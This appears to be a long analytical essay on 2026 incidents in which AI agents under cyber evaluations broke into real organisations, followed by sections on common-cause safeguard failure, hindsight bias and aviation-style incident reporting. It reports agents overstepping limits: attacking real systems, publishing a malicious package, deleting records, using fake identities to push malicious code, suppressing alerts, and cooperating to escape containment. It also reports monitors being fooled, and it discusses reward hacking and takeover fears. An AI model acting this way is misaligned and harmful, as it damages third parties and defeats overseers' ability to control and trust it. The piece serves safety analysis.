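Anthropic had switched off the filters that block hacking requests, as OpenAI had for its own hacking test. Meta and Google have said less about their settings. Anthropic later found that its filters would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. But the filters would also have blocked the exercises almost immediately, because the instructions asked for a cyberattack. Anthropic needed a safeguard that would let an agent attack the simulated company but stop it from going any further.

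Instead, the company mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the tests. Its search in July found breaches in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic has not said how large its usual samples were, but if it had reviewed a random 1% of these runs, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06, or 6%.

Irregular typically had only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations and return the results. The breaches tended to occur hundreds of steps into a run, and existing monitoring tools also flagged the hacking that the agents were supposed to do.

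The open connection was a latent condition, present before any agent used it, and would have been much easier to find than the breaches. A tester could have found it by trying to load an outside website before the exercise started.

Reading more transcripts might not have exposed the most worrying case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran. Anthropic later gave the transcript to an AI monitor designed to catch sabotage and reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged about 50% of the agent's actions when it could not see the agent's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because it accepted the agent's conclusion that its surroundings were simulated. In another incident, the monitor probably caught the breach only because the agent described the harm in its reasoning. These results suggest that monitoring agents' reasoning is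 useful but can repeat an agent's mistakes. OpenAI also began monitoring agents' reasoning more widely after the Hugging Face intrusion.

The two victim organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident known at the time had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic then disclosed an earlier incident, from January, that had gone undetected for about seven months.

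### Whether the agents knew that their targets were real

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the agents had said they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, after restarting Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the agent more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on.

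An older model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic mentioned the data but not the deletions in its July account. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Its position resembled that of OpenAI's agents, which had no useful way to report that a task was impossible.

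Only one of the Anthropic models, an internal research model, stopped after identifying its target as real. This may have been chance, because the model usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode.

Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, defended the company by saying that Gemini had stopped in all three of its cases. In Bagian's terms, Google is claiming three good catches, which is better evidence than Anthropic's one. But Gemini stopped only after it had got into the companies' systems. Without similar reruns, outsiders cannot tell whether Gemini would usually stop or just happened to in these three cases.

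Training may be another common cause, since the developers all reward models for completing tasks. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs, while eight of its ordinary models never did. This suggests that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in its own incidents.

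### The UK institute's test

AISI's case shows that the contractor's mistake does not fully explain the incidents. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters. It tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to press a maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

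Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, far above Anthropic's one in 23,500. The rates are not directly comparable, because AISI counted less serious actions and many of Anthropic's runs may have had no open connection. But they suggest that this behaviour may be much more common when agents have internet access and a hard task.

Some of AISI's prompts contained errors that led agents to believe the task had no permitted solution. This probably encouraged them to look elsewhere, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Anthropic had suggested in July that clearer limits in the prompt would probably have kept its agents off the internet, but AISI's results make that less certain. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt named the networks agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but it did not specify what they were forbidden to do on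 the internet.

AISI detected the problem within three days, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. General network monitoring was much faster than transcript review had been at Anthropic, probably because AISI ran the test on its own equipment, with its own security staff watching.

Anthropic had also been strengthening its security. In April it began a company-wide effort, to which it moved about 150 product engineers, and it set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". While the work was under way, Anthropic's agents were breaking into other organisations from a contractor's environment.

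### Whether one event warned the others

If anyone had noticed the January incident, they could have prevented the later ones. OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July finally prompted a search. Anthropic began its review and halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It told Irregular on 27 July. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website. OpenAI's disclosure therefore seems to have led, through Anthropic and Irregular, to the discovery of another breach by its own models.

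Anthropic learned from an incident at OpenAI that had a different technical cause. OpenAI's agents had exploited a software flaw to get out, whereas Anthropic's had used an open connection. Anthropic checked whether any agent had reached the internet when it should not have. A review that looked only for the flaw in OpenAI's case would have found nothing.

AISI reacted less quickly. It started its test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, with internet access and the filters off. It later admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. Staff may have thought that news of agents escaping from a sealed environment did not apply to an unsealed test, though AISI has not said so.

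By 24 July Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, but it did not publish this until 30 July, after AISI had stopped its own test of the same model. Anthropic's posts do not mention a private warning to AISI. Six days is a short time to investigate three breaches and contact the victims, but a brief message to other organisations testing Mythos 5 would have taken much less time and might have ended AISI's test sooner.

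Google also learned of its incidents in late July, but it did not disclose them until the Wall Street Journal found out. It told the Guardian that it had not needed to disclose them because the models had done no damage, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). By then Irregular had fixed the fault and other developers had described it, so Google's silence probably caused no further breaches, but for seven weeks it made the problem look smaller than it was.

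### What they changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused internal ones. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments remained closed until staff could review them or update their monitoring. Outside evaluations resumed too, under new rules for testers who use models with reduced filters. They must:

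- keep the test off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation
- have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision
- confirm that the task has a solution
- tell the agent what it may and may not do
- monitor each run live and end it if the agent goes out of bounds.

The requirement to verify isolation would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. The other requirements matter more for tests like AISI's, which need some internet access. AISI is introducing tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that its tasks are solvable. It will also require staff to justify internet access each time.

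Irregular says it will agree each test's set-up with its customers in writing, recheck fictional names before each run, and have a team challenge its assumptions about containment. OpenAI promised to review how it works with outside testers, and Adkins said Google had worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Meta said little about the incident, and Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, described its statement as "very brief and vague".

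Changes to the models have helped, but they do not replace these controls. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after saying that the environment was simulated, which was true, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave on the real internet.

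### What outsiders still cannot check

According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Irregular has not said how many incidents there were in total. Meta has not published a full account either. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites an unnamed source who said Meta's agent had changed the victim's internal systems, but ComplexDiscovery noted in August that Meta had not confirmed this. The only source for the claim that Gemini caused no damage is Google itself.

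Anthropic has been more open. It published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and agreed to an investigation by METR, which had examined OpenAI's agents under narrower terms. This time METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend it. METR's November report on Anthropic's research was a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

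Anthropic found the January incident while gathering transcripts for METR, before the investigation had properly begun. Its own search in July had not found the incident because it missed a set of tests with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity, though this result depends on what the company considers severe. On 9 October it disclosed more unwanted activity by its agents without naming the websites involved. Two sources told The New York Times that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which did not process them (quoted in Willison, 2026).

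## Why separate safeguards fail together

Most of the organisations in these cases had more than one safeguard. OpenAI, for example, kept its agents in isolated environments on a restricted network, with monitoring tools and staff on call. Designers expect one safeguard to stop whatever gets past another, and they sometimes calculate the probability that something will get past them all. If the safeguards depend on one another, that calculation can be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more.

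### The arithmetic of independent safeguards

Suppose that a system has three safeguards, and that each fails once in every hundred times it is needed. (The failure rates in this and the following examples are invented.) If the failures are independent, so that one makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all three fail on the same occasion is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

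Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. When they do, three mediocre devices can make an excellent system, which is why layered safeguards are so attractive. But if the failure of one always brought down the other two, the chance of the same three devices all failing would be about one in a hundred at best.

Kroll and colleagues complain that organisations often multiply low failure rates in this way and then ignore the risk because the result is so small. The rates may come from each part's manufacturer, and they usually apply only if the part is properly maintained. A careful analyst can include dependence in the calculation, but only for connections that someone has thought of.

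### A shared cause

Now add a common cause. On one occasion in a thousand, a single condition disables all three safeguards. The chance that they all fail becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001, or about one in a thousand.

The chance that all three safeguards fail together is about one in a thousand. That is a thousand times the figure for independent failures, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. Engineers could make each safeguard ten times more reliable, or add a fourth that the same condition disables, and the result would barely change. Halving the chance of the common cause would roughly halve the risk.

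Testing the safeguards one at a time is a poor way to find the problem. In this example, each safeguard would fail about 1.1% of the time instead of 1%, and a tester would need tens of thousands of trials to tell those rates apart. It is quicker to check what the safeguards share, such as a power supply, a contractor or a password.

Separate safeguards may also share an assumption. In the hacking tests of 2026, everyone expected the agents to carry out attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore switched off their filters. The same expectation made it hard for staff, monitoring tools and some of the agents to tell a real breach from the exercise. The test setting thus weakened the filters, the alarm, the monitoring and the models' own restraint, which seem like four separate safeguards.

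This common cause is harder to remove than the open internet connection at Irregular, because a company can't measure hacking ability without letting a model hack. But the company can make sure that at least one safeguard works the same way whatever the agent's task is, such as a network that blocks all outside traffic.

### Pressure on several safeguards at once

An organisation can also weaken its safeguards without any single event disabling them. Rasmussen expected safeguards to decay together under cost pressure, and a deadline can briefly have the same effect. Suppose each of the three safeguards normally fails one time in a hundred. In one month out of ten, staff rush to meet a deadline and skip checks, and each safeguard then fails one time in five.

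Over the whole period, each safeguard fails 2.9% of the time. An analyst who multiplied the three averages would expect them all to fail about once in 41,000 occasions. The correct figure is

0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.0008, or about one in 1,250.

This is 33 times higher, and nearly all of the risk falls in the rushed months. Within any one month the safeguards still fail independently, so an engineer looking for a shared cable or password would not find one.

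Kroll and colleagues describe several disasters that followed a rush. At Chernobyl, a safety test started many hours late because nearby factories needed the power to meet their end-of-quarter quotas, and the late shift did not recognise the hazardous state of the reactor. The US Navy shortened the overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion, leaving out safety-critical work, and later lost the submarine. (Investigators never established what sank it, so this example is weaker.)

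Standard risk assessments have no obvious way to account for such pressure. In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) reviewed methods for evaluating the risk of AI and other systems, and found none whose equation explicitly included how people, technology and organisations work together. Their example is a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI model predicts whether leaking gas will become flammable within 200 seconds, and human operators decide what to do. They compared a basic design with one that also monitored the AI model and checked its input data.

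In the standard equation, these additions look like a net gain because the model misses fewer dangerous leaks. The equation leaves out whether the operators are trained to use the new equipment and whether their managers care more about speed than safety. Flehmig and colleagues propose an extra factor for this, ranging from just above 0 when a system's parts work well together to 2 when they work badly together.

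If the factor is a simple multiplier, bad organisation could at most double the risk compared with a neutral value of 1. That seems far too little, given that pressure in one month out of ten raised the overall risk about 800 times in the deadline example. Flehmig and colleagues also give no formula for combining their measures of technology, people and organisation, so assessors would have to use their own judgement. But they are right that if a review counts only the technical benefit of each device, it will nearly always favour adding another one.

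### Agents that search and share

Hot gas in a booster rocket reaches whichever seal is in its path, so an engineer can sensibly ask how often that seal fails. But an AI agent may try one approach after another to complete its task, so the chance that a safeguard fails also depends on the number of attempts.

Suppose that a safeguard has a weakness which an agent finds once in a thousand independent attempts. The chance that nobody finds it in a thousand attempts is 0.999 multiplied by itself a thousand times, or about 0.37. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore

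1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

After 5,000 attempts, the chance that an agent has found the weakness is over 99%. To keep that chance to 1% over 1,000 attempts, the weakness would have to be obscure enough that an agent finds it only about once in 100,000 attempts.

Sharing makes a further difference. Suppose that there are three safeguards, each with a separate weakness of this kind, and a thousand agents that each get one attempt at each safeguard. If the agents work alone, one of them has to find all three weaknesses, and the chance that any of them does so is about one in a million. If they can tell one another what they find, the group needs to find each weakness only once:

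0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.25, or one in four.

The agents and the safeguards are the same in both cases. The only change is that the agents can communicate.

These figures are rough. Copies of the same model tend to try the same things, so a thousand attempts may amount to far fewer independent ones. But if the model is good at finding a particular weakness, the first few copies may find it. The calculation also assumes that nobody responds during the search. A search usually produces many failed attempts before it succeeds, so it gives an organisation more precursor events to notice than a hidden fault in a valve does.

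### What OpenAI concluded about independence

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI concluded that it should never assume any single control is fully robust. It wants each security objective to have "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls", covering prevention, detection and mitigation. It warns that agents can combine weaknesses into a route that nobody would see by assessing each one separately, and that they may attack the controls themselves. It also wants AI agents to keep testing its protections, because engineers can accidentally open a gap through several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks.

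Making safeguards independent is sensible and deals directly with common causes, because it stops one discovery from defeating every safeguard. But a group of agents can still make a separate discovery for each safeguard and share them. The safeguards in the one-in-four example were already independent, and a group that shared its discoveries still had a good chance of getting past them all. It therefore matters at least as much to keep agents from communicating and to stop them when they start searching.

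Safeguards are also hard to keep independent when they are AI models. A model that monitors an agent, or tests a network for gaps, may have the same blind spots as the agent if both come from similar training. It can also adopt the agent's mistakes, as Anthropic's monitor did when it read an agent's reasoning and accepted the false premise that the agent's surroundings were simulated.

OpenAI seems to wrongly assume that the causes of the intrusion were independent. It calls the intrusion an outlier that came from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents. These would rarely coincide if they were unrelated, but an agent with an impossible task has more reason to persist and to look for help from other agents. Once OpenAI had given persistent agents impossible tasks and a shared place to write, the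 combination was not very surprising. OpenAI later had to notify dozens of other organisations about its agents' behaviour, which also makes the intrusion look less like an outlier.

### The argument over Reason's model

James Reason's picture of holes lining up in slices of Swiss cheese did much to popularise layered safeguards, but critics say it encourages people to treat failures as chance events. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) quotes Nancy Leveson's objection that the model assumes independent barriers and "some randomness" in whether the holes line up. Kroll and colleagues agree that it treats failure as random. According to Safeguard's *pure reason*, the picture is also static. Reason once drew a mouse nibbling at one of the layers, but the model still did not explain how safeguards wear away.

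Reason answered critics of his model in a 2006 paper with Erik Hollnagel and Jean Pariès for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. Hollnagel had himself criticised the model as too linear in 2004. The three conceded that no experiment could refute the model, a weakness it shared with Freud's model, but said that "it was never intended to be a scientific model on that level". In 2008 Reason wrote that practical usefulness mattered more than finding a single right view of accidents. He still considered the model systemic, because it was mainly about how unsafe acts and latent conditions combine to breach safeguards.

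This is a fair defence of the picture as a teaching aid, but it doesn't really answer the objection about randomness. If the picture was never meant to support calculations, nobody should use it to justify multiplying three small probabilities.

Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, accepts that safeguards are often not independent, but says that this is "not the fault of the model". In his view, major accidents happen because safeguards that were supposed to be in place were not, and very rarely because of an extraordinary coincidence. Asking why several were missing leads to organisational causes, possibly only a few. On this reading, Reason's latent conditions can themselves be common causes, since one decision by a manager may weaken several safeguards.

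Hopkins also defends Reason against Leveson's claim that Reason had merely reinvented an older theory, which compared accidents to a row of falling dominoes. Each falling domino knocks over the next, whereas Reason expected the second safeguard to hold when the first failed. Leveson's two criticisms are hard to reconcile, because safeguards that fall like dominoes depend completely on one another, so they cannot be independent.

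I think Hopkins is right about Reason's text, but the critics have a point about what people may take from the picture. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 survey of health professionals who were comfortable with the model. Most knew that a slice was a safeguard and a hole was a failure, but only about half correctly read the arrow as the path to an accident. Few understood that a hole could be either a latent condition or an unsafe act. Someone who misses the latent conditions will probably also miss the possibility that a single latent condition made several holes.

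### Old organisational failures or new conduct by agents?

A related dispute concerns what safety researchers should study. Kroll and colleagues think that the AI industry is repeating mistakes that other industries have already made. They list six "unlearned lessons", which are set out here beside similar cases from automation and AI:

| Lesson | Older example | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations perceive risk poorly | Knowledge of the Challenger seals was scattered | OpenAI's teams each knew part of what its agents were doing |
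| Incentives override safety | Boeing suppressed safety work on the 737 MAX | Uber used one operator per car so that it could run more cars |
| Permanent rush uses up safety margins | The Soviet Union hurried to build reactors | Irregular had 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations |
| Staff suppress bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a worrying stress test | Dutch officials did not act on Sandra Palmen's memo |
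| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl's operators said that they had followed procedures | Each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial alone |
| Designers push responsibility onto operators and users | The pilots of Air France flight 447 took the blame for its crash | Only the operator of Uber's car faced charges |

Kroll and colleagues also reject the framing of risk "from AI", which treats AI as a disaster in itself. They think it draws attention away from real systems, where harm comes from how people, machines and organisations interact. In their view, much of what researchers call AI safety, including alignment, merely improves a component.

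By contrast, Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion, thinks the agents' own conduct is new and alarming. Before the investigation, she had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, but she found a large group cooperating on long projects. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something. Six months earlier, the typical public case of cheating had involved a single agent that edited a test or read an answer file. Compared with those cases, she felt the intrusion was more than halfway to an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people.

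One way to test these views is to change either the model or its surroundings and keep the other the same. Anthropic changed the model when it simulated one of its incidents, and two newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5. The company and the simulated network were the same, so the difference must have come mainly from the models, which is good evidence for Cotra's view.

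OpenAI changed its models' surroundings and found that they could be far less prone to break into infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers get. This supports Kroll and colleagues' argument that nobody can judge a component's safety apart from its use. Both companies were testing their own models, and an agent may behave differently if it suspects a simulation. Still, the two results together suggest that it makes little sense to ask how much of the intrusion was organisational and how much came from the agents.

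An explanation based only on organisations leaves out how agents respond to repairs. Unlike water behind a replaced valve, agents can look for another way out. After OpenAI repaired its package server in early July, its agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests restarting. The agents' conduct was also a product of the organisation, as Kroll and colleagues could reply, because people at OpenAI had trained them and rewarded some of their cheating. Someone still has to study what that training produced. Reason himself worried in 1997 that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards distant causes, as Larouzee and Le Coze note. An investigator who went straight from the intrusion to OpenAI's management culture could make that mistake.

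Cotra's view has gaps too. Nobody can measure the distance to an AI takeover, so "more than halfway" mostly expresses how alarmed she was. Human employees have also often worked together to game a target, so the agents' cooperation is less unusual than their number and the speed at which they organised. The future she fears also depends heavily on people. Agents would first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and interfere with the systems meant to detect it. The company would then have to keep supplying computing power and hand over more and more of its work without noticing. Most of the six lessons describe how an organisation could let that happen.

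For now, organisational repairs are probably the better use of effort, because staff can check whether they work. A tester can find out in a minute whether an environment has an internet connection, whereas Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in its models. But staff can check repairs only while they can trust their monitoring tools, and some of OpenAI's agents could already suppress alerts.

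## Recognising and reporting precursors before an accident

Every case so far starts with a known failure and works backwards, so a sceptic could fairly object that precursor events are obvious only afterwards. Anyone who knows that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face can see that a message board shared by isolated agents was a bad sign, but to the staff who saw it in June it was one oddity among many. If the objection is right, a company that watches for precursors will either miss them or constantly stop work for things that turn out to be harmless.

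### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

The best-known evidence for this objection is a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), which reports three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group received only the passage. Each of the four other groups also received a sentence presenting a different outcome as what had really happened, so three of the four had false information.

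One set of students who read about the war gave these average estimates:

| Outcome | Students told no outcome | Students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff used four events and ran two of them twice, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, students rated an outcome as more likely if they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Their belief about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who thought the British had won gave 5.8 to the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1.

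In the second experiment, 80 students read the outcome but had to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third, students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. So an investigator who tries to ignore the outcome will probably succeed only slightly, even when trying to be fair to the people who were there.

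The effect may be less dependable than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the study. One, with 890 participants, found a moderate effect of 0.6 standard deviations. The other two, which also looked at depressive symptoms, did not find the effect.

Even at full strength, hindsight bias doesn't justify dismissing every missed warning as an illusion. A shift of about ten points makes an outcome look somewhat more likely than it was, but doesn't make a hidden danger look obvious. The distortion may be larger in a real investigation, because Fischhoff's students all worked from the same short passage, whereas an investigator picks a dozen facts from thousands of records after learning the outcome. The best protection is evidence from before the event, such as Sandra Palmen's 2017 memo. Hindsight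 can exaggerate how much attention the memo deserved, but it can't have changed the contents.

Fischhoff worried most that hindsight bias would keep people from learning. If a disaster seems unsurprising in retrospect, people have little reason to revise the beliefs that left them unprepared for it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) likewise describes underestimating how much one has to learn as a form of overconfidence.

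### One event under several names

In hindsight, people also group together events that they had recorded in separate categories at the time. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, gives an example from American air traffic control. When two aircraft came closer than the rules allowed, staff recorded an "operational error" if they held a controller responsible and a "pilot deviation" if they held a pilot responsible. The two kinds of record went into separate databases and were analysed differently, which made it hard to find shared causes. Controllers did not report one near miss over La Guardia Airport, because it did not meet the formal definition of an operational error.

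These labels determine who has to answer for an event and who spends time on it, so people have reasons unrelated, or nearly unrelated, to danger for preferring one label over another. Tamuz describes a blood bank that thoroughly investigated certain events that could not have hurt a patient, because they could have prompted a visit from the regulator. In a hospital pharmacy, the definition of a reportable error led staff to report too few errors to the hospital, although it helped the pharmacists learn among themselves.

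OpenAI's late-May team similarly had to choose whether to classify an event as reward hacking or a security breach. An organisation can reduce this problem by recording what happened first and classifying it afterwards, and by keeping its definitions broad. According to Tamuz, the FAA's automatic surveillance of aircraft separation used precise definitions and mostly found conditions that experts already knew about, whereas a reporting system with a loose definition could reveal new ones.

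### Why most alarms are false

A broad definition brings in more events, nearly all of them harmless. Suppose that a company records 1,000 anomalies in a year, of which 5 are serious. Its reviewers raise the alarm for 80% of the serious anomalies and, by mistake, for 5% of the harmless ones. (All the figures are invented.) The number of alarms is

5 × 0.80 + 995 × 0.05 = 4 + 49.75 ≈ 54.

Only 4 of the year's 54 alarms are real. The reviewers judge 95% of harmless anomalies correctly, but about 93% of their alarms are still false because harmless anomalies far outnumber dangerous ones. A manager who ignored every alarm would be right about 50 times a year and wrong four times. After an accident, the investigator's report would describe the alarm that preceded it, but probably not the 50 false ones.

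Better detection would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real, because reviewers who caught all 5 serious anomalies would still raise about 50 false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would leave about 14 alarms, of which 4 would be real. The company could also give each of the 54 alarms to a second reviewer with the same accuracy. If the two reviewers made independent mistakes, the second would pass on about 3.2 real alarms and 2.5 false ones, so more than half would be real. But together they would miss about 1.8 of the 5 serious anomalies, whereas a single reviewer would miss 1. They would do worse than this if they had the same training and blind spots.

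### Rules fixed in advance, and trends

A low share of real alarms is a good reason not to treat each one as a crisis, but not to ignore them, because the right response also depends on how much harm a pause does. With 4 real alarms in 54, pausing for all of them is worthwhile if a serious event would do more than about 13 times as much harm as a pause, assuming that the pause prevents it. If each pause delays testing by half a day, pausing is worthwhile when a serious event would cause a delay of more than about a week.

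People are bad at making this calculation on the spot, as OpenAI's on-call staff had to on 27 June 2026. A rule set in advance, such as stopping any test whose isolation has failed, means they don't have to make it.

A rule of this kind also helps an investigator judge more fairly whether criticism of the company relies on hindsight. The investigator can apply the rule to the whole record, including the months in which nothing went wrong, and count how often it would have stopped work. If it would have stopped two runs a year, including the one that led to an accident, the company has little excuse for not having had the rule. The company's reluctance is easier to understand if the rule would have stopped 300 runs a year.

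Rules that require staff to stop work at a set limit cover only the problems somebody has thought of, and staff who keep stopping for false alarms will want to relax them. NASA had a standard for its space shuttle seals, and its engineers moved away from it one reasonable step at a time. It would help if someone outside the team had to approve each change to a limit.

Events that look minor individually can be judged together as a series. Suppose that a company's agents get onto the internet without permission an average of four times a month. If the cases are independent and nothing has changed, the chance of seeing twelve or more in a given month is about one in 1,100. A manager who sees twelve can conclude that something has probably changed without knowing which of them, if any, was dangerous. If California's complaint is right that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during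 testing, the company had enough events to analyse in this way.

A count of escapes has to allow for the amount of testing, since a company that runs three times as many agents should expect roughly three times as many escapes. Agents that pass methods to one another will also produce clusters, which break the assumption that escapes are independent, though such clusters are worth investigating anyway. For most AI developers, a count is more useful than a ranking because they lack the failure rates that nuclear analysts use to score single events.

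### How aviation gets people to report near misses

Tamuz compares two ways of collecting aviation safety data, automatic surveillance and voluntary reporting. Surveillance gives more reliable counts of events but reveals less about why they happened. People who report an event can explain why it happened, but the number of reports depends on their incentives to report. An increase in reports may therefore mean that flying has become more dangerous, or only that pilots have more reason to report.

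The best-known voluntary scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States. NASA manages it, the FAA pays for it, and a contractor runs it day to day. Pilots send most of the reports, but anyone who works in aviation may report anything that seemed significant to them. The scheme does not take reports of accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

Analysts, who are retired pilots and air traffic controllers, first sort the reports by importance for safety. They pass on urgent hazards for immediate action, and they study and code other significant reports in detail. They can call the reporter with questions but do not investigate independently. After an accident, they search the database for near misses in similar conditions. They also brief the FAA and publish a newsletter with examples, such as a pilot who noticed during take-off that another aircraft was landing just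 in front of him.

Two protections make people willing to report. Analysts remove the names of the people and the airlines, so that nobody can use a report for discipline or in court. The FAA also grants limited immunity. It may still take action against a pilot who broke a rule and reported it, but it will not suspend the pilot's certificate, so the pilot can keep flying. The FAA's separate system for near collisions offers no such protection, so the agency can act against pilots based on their own reports.

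Giving immunity to pilots who report incidents has drawbacks. Some pilots send a few terse lines about a wrong altitude, apparently just to protect themselves, though others describe in detail how an event could have become an accident, even when they have broken no rule and gain nothing by reporting. Regulators also give up some of their power to punish, but they seem to have gained something worthwhile in return. Reports to the scheme showed that even drinking coffee in the cockpit could dangerously distract a crew, and regulators restricted such distractions.

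The scheme's main weakness is that its staff can only give advice. They noticed that skilled pilots had nearly lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even when following at the prescribed distance. This information did not reach the right people at the FAA, which took no corrective action until after several accidents. American Airlines set up its own programme with the FAA and the pilots' union, in which the people who read the reports could also change procedures. Pilots who reported an unintentional violation received a reprimand instead of a penalty. But an airline sees only its own events, so it may treat an event as a one-off when a national database would show a pattern.

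AI developers could copy much of aviation's incident-reporting system, but anonymity would be harder to provide. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes, whereas only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a detailed account of an agent's escape might identify the company. Employees may also fear their employer more than they fear a regulator, and immunity from official penalties would not protect them from their employer. A scheme would need to protect people who report incidents from dismissal and from claims that they had broken a confidentiality agreement.

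At least one organisation in the field has published what it regards as its own near misses. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its AI services in March and used a substantial amount of credit, and that in May others tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its systems it had accidentally exposed. It increased its security spending in response. The May event fits the usual definition of a near miss, but the March theft cost METR money, so it was a small incident.

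AI developers currently rely more on surveillance, mostly software that watches what their agents do. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes a test of such software at Anthropic. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered their notes and brainstorming, and METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. The result still suggests that a company should not rely on surveillance alone, and that reports from colleagues who notice something odd would be a useful second source.

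### Three ways to sort the causes

Once an organisation has a report, it must work out which causes to fix. Aviation investigators often use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. In the Uber crash, the operator's long glances away from the road would be the unsafe act. Driving a familiar loop alone at night would be a precondition. Managers who seldom looked at the cabin video would come under supervision, and the wish to run more cars under organisational influences.

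Because every analyst uses the same levels, an airline can compare hundreds of events and see, for instance, that poor supervision keeps recurring. But the scheme starts from something a person did wrong, so it would be awkward to apply to the American healthcare model that underestimated how ill Black patients were. In that case, nobody on the front line did anything unsafe.

Nancy Leveson's method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory, starts from the hazard. In Tempe the hazard was a moving car with a person in its path and nobody about to brake. The analyst lists everyone and everything that should have prevented this, including the software, the operator, Uber's managers and the state of Arizona. For each, the analyst asks what it was supposed to control, what information it had, and why its action made sense at the time. This reveals mismatches that a classification scheme can miss,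 such as Uber's engineers relying on an attentive operator while its managers halved the crew. However, each analysis takes a lot of work and produces a long account that is hard to combine with others.

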